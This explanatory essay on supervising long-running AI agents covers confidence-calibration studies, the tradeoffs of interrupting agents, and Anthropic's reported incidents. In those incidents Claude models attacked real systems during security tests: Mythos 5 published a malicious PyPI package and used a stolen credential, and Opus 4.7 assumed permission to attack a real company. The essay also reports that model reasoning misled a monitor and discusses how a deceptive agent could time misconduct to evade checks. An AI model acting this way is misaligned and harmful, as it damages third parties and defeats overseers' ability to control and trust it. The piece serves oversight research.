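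*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence through long research tasks in five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. Halfway through, the agents' stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. No measure tested had an AUROC above 0.60 at that point. By the end, the AUROC for stated confidence had risen to 0.85, although the agents were still much too confident.

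Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search and start another, and confidence in an abandoned search is weak evidence about the final answer. On one set of browsing questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Partway through a run, GLM-4.7's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72 on command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on the research tasks.

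Falling confidence can also be a misleading sign. In the coding experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. A supervisor who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it, and recommends using the agent's stated confidence to rank cases rather than as a probability. A separate program can estimate confidence instead. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses features of the whole trajectory, including the model's uncertainty in its first steps and how its confidence changed.

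These measurements suggest that serious errors often enter early, when the agent's confidence is least informative. An early check should therefore compare the plan with the task, and the agent's main assumptions with the evidence, rather than rely on a confidence score.

### The case for fewer interruptions

Interrupting an agent can do harm even when the supervisor is good at predicting failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% at best. An agent based on GLM-4.7 did no better than before.

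Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

$$pr-(1-p)d,$$

so intervention helps only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a trial of 50 household tasks with another agent, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. It could therefore help only if more than 82% of runs were going to fail. The actual figure was 89%, and in the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. If only half of the runs had been going to fail, intervention with the same rescue and ruin rates would have lowered the success rate by 22 points.

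Li and colleagues also found that waiting worked better on research tasks. One method made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Another let it finish and, if its final confidence was low, restarted the task and told the agent its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more accurate results for both models on all three benchmarks, with a similar number of steps.

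Agents' recovery rates also support intervening selectively, since an agent that would fix a mistake within two or three steps doesn't need help. Duan and colleagues recommend intervening only on errors that the agent probably won't fix, but they didn't test any interventions.

The case is strong for agents that search and read, because a failed attempt wastes only time. It is much weaker when an agent can delete records or attack a computer, since a restart doesn't undo the harm. The interventions in these experiments were also crude, and the agents were much less capable than the best ones in late 2026.

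A monitor that reads a copy of the record can't distract the agent, so a supervisor can check a run often and interrupt it rarely. Only the interruptions have to pass the test above. Because a check can raise a false alarm and lead to a needless interruption, the best interval between checks is longer than it would be without false alarms.

### Models told that the internet was simulated

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. It disclosed a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

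In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of nearly 1,900 actions. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model described its surroundings as a simulation.

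Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that it was dealing with real systems. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 assessed each result from the run separately and judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way after only about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because researchers asked the fresh copies directly but counted only what the original model happened to mention. Even so, the model could evidently recognize the evidence when it saw it without the preceding context.

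The model's stated doubts also faded. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. The share was about 15% by action 250 and later fell to almost zero. It jumped to about 40% after the software compressed the model's context for the second time, which fits the idea that the accumulated record was sustaining the assumption.

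A wrong initial assumption can therefore persist even when the agent receives real observations after every action. By analogy with the earlier formula for a self-correcting agent, Mythos 5 seems to have barely moved its estimate toward the observations on this question. The same false premise shaped each step, so the failure resembles a misspecified model more than an accumulation of small mistakes.

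But the assumption doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. In one experiment, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then mentioned this possibility in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, yet it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of continuations.

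The other incidents also weaken the explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It touched the company's system in 69% of continuations. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An unreleased research model did believe it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic gave it an approved way to abandon its broken task, it quit every time within four turns of discovering the fault. So pressure to finish an impossible task seems to have mattered too.

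Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. A persistent wrong assumption seems to explain much of how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence, but only part of why it continued.

A warning can also become less effective as a run continues. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of continuations if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A supervisor can't count on one warning to last through an unattended run, and blocking a forbidden action is safer than relying on the agent to keep following the rule.

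The model's reasoning also misled a monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half when it couldn't. Yet the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't written that it was causing harm. These results support using two reviewers, only one of which sees the reasoning.

The incidents also show how one developer, Anthropic, supervised long runs in practice. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no person took a turn in them. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a later search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January, and staff found it only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan picked out. People mostly investigated after the harm had happened. However, these were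 internal tests, and companies may watch agents more closely in ordinary work.

Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In its coding product's automatic mode, a classifier reviews proposed actions before they run, and the software asks the user after three refusals in a row. That classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, which looked like the ordinary security exercise the model was supposed to be doing.

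### Deliberate deception

The check-interval formula assumes that errors are accidental and occur independently of the check schedule. A deceptive agent could violate this assumption by waiting until a check had passed, or by choosing the actions that the check is worst at detecting. A monitor that catches 90% of ordinary errors might catch almost none of the deliberate ones. Unannounced checks, and checks of systems that the agent can't alter, should make deception harder, but the formula can't be used to calculate how many are enough.

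Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that read the model's internal activity also gave weak signs of unstated doubts. Both results are reasons to be wary of using an agent's own account to rule out deception, though neither proves it.

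Better forecasts of success wouldn't be enough to oversee a long run either. An agent might complete its assigned task while also doing something forbidden, and its confidence that the task would succeed could still be accurate. Tests that make an agent continue a record of sabotage show that misconduct can carry over into its later actions.
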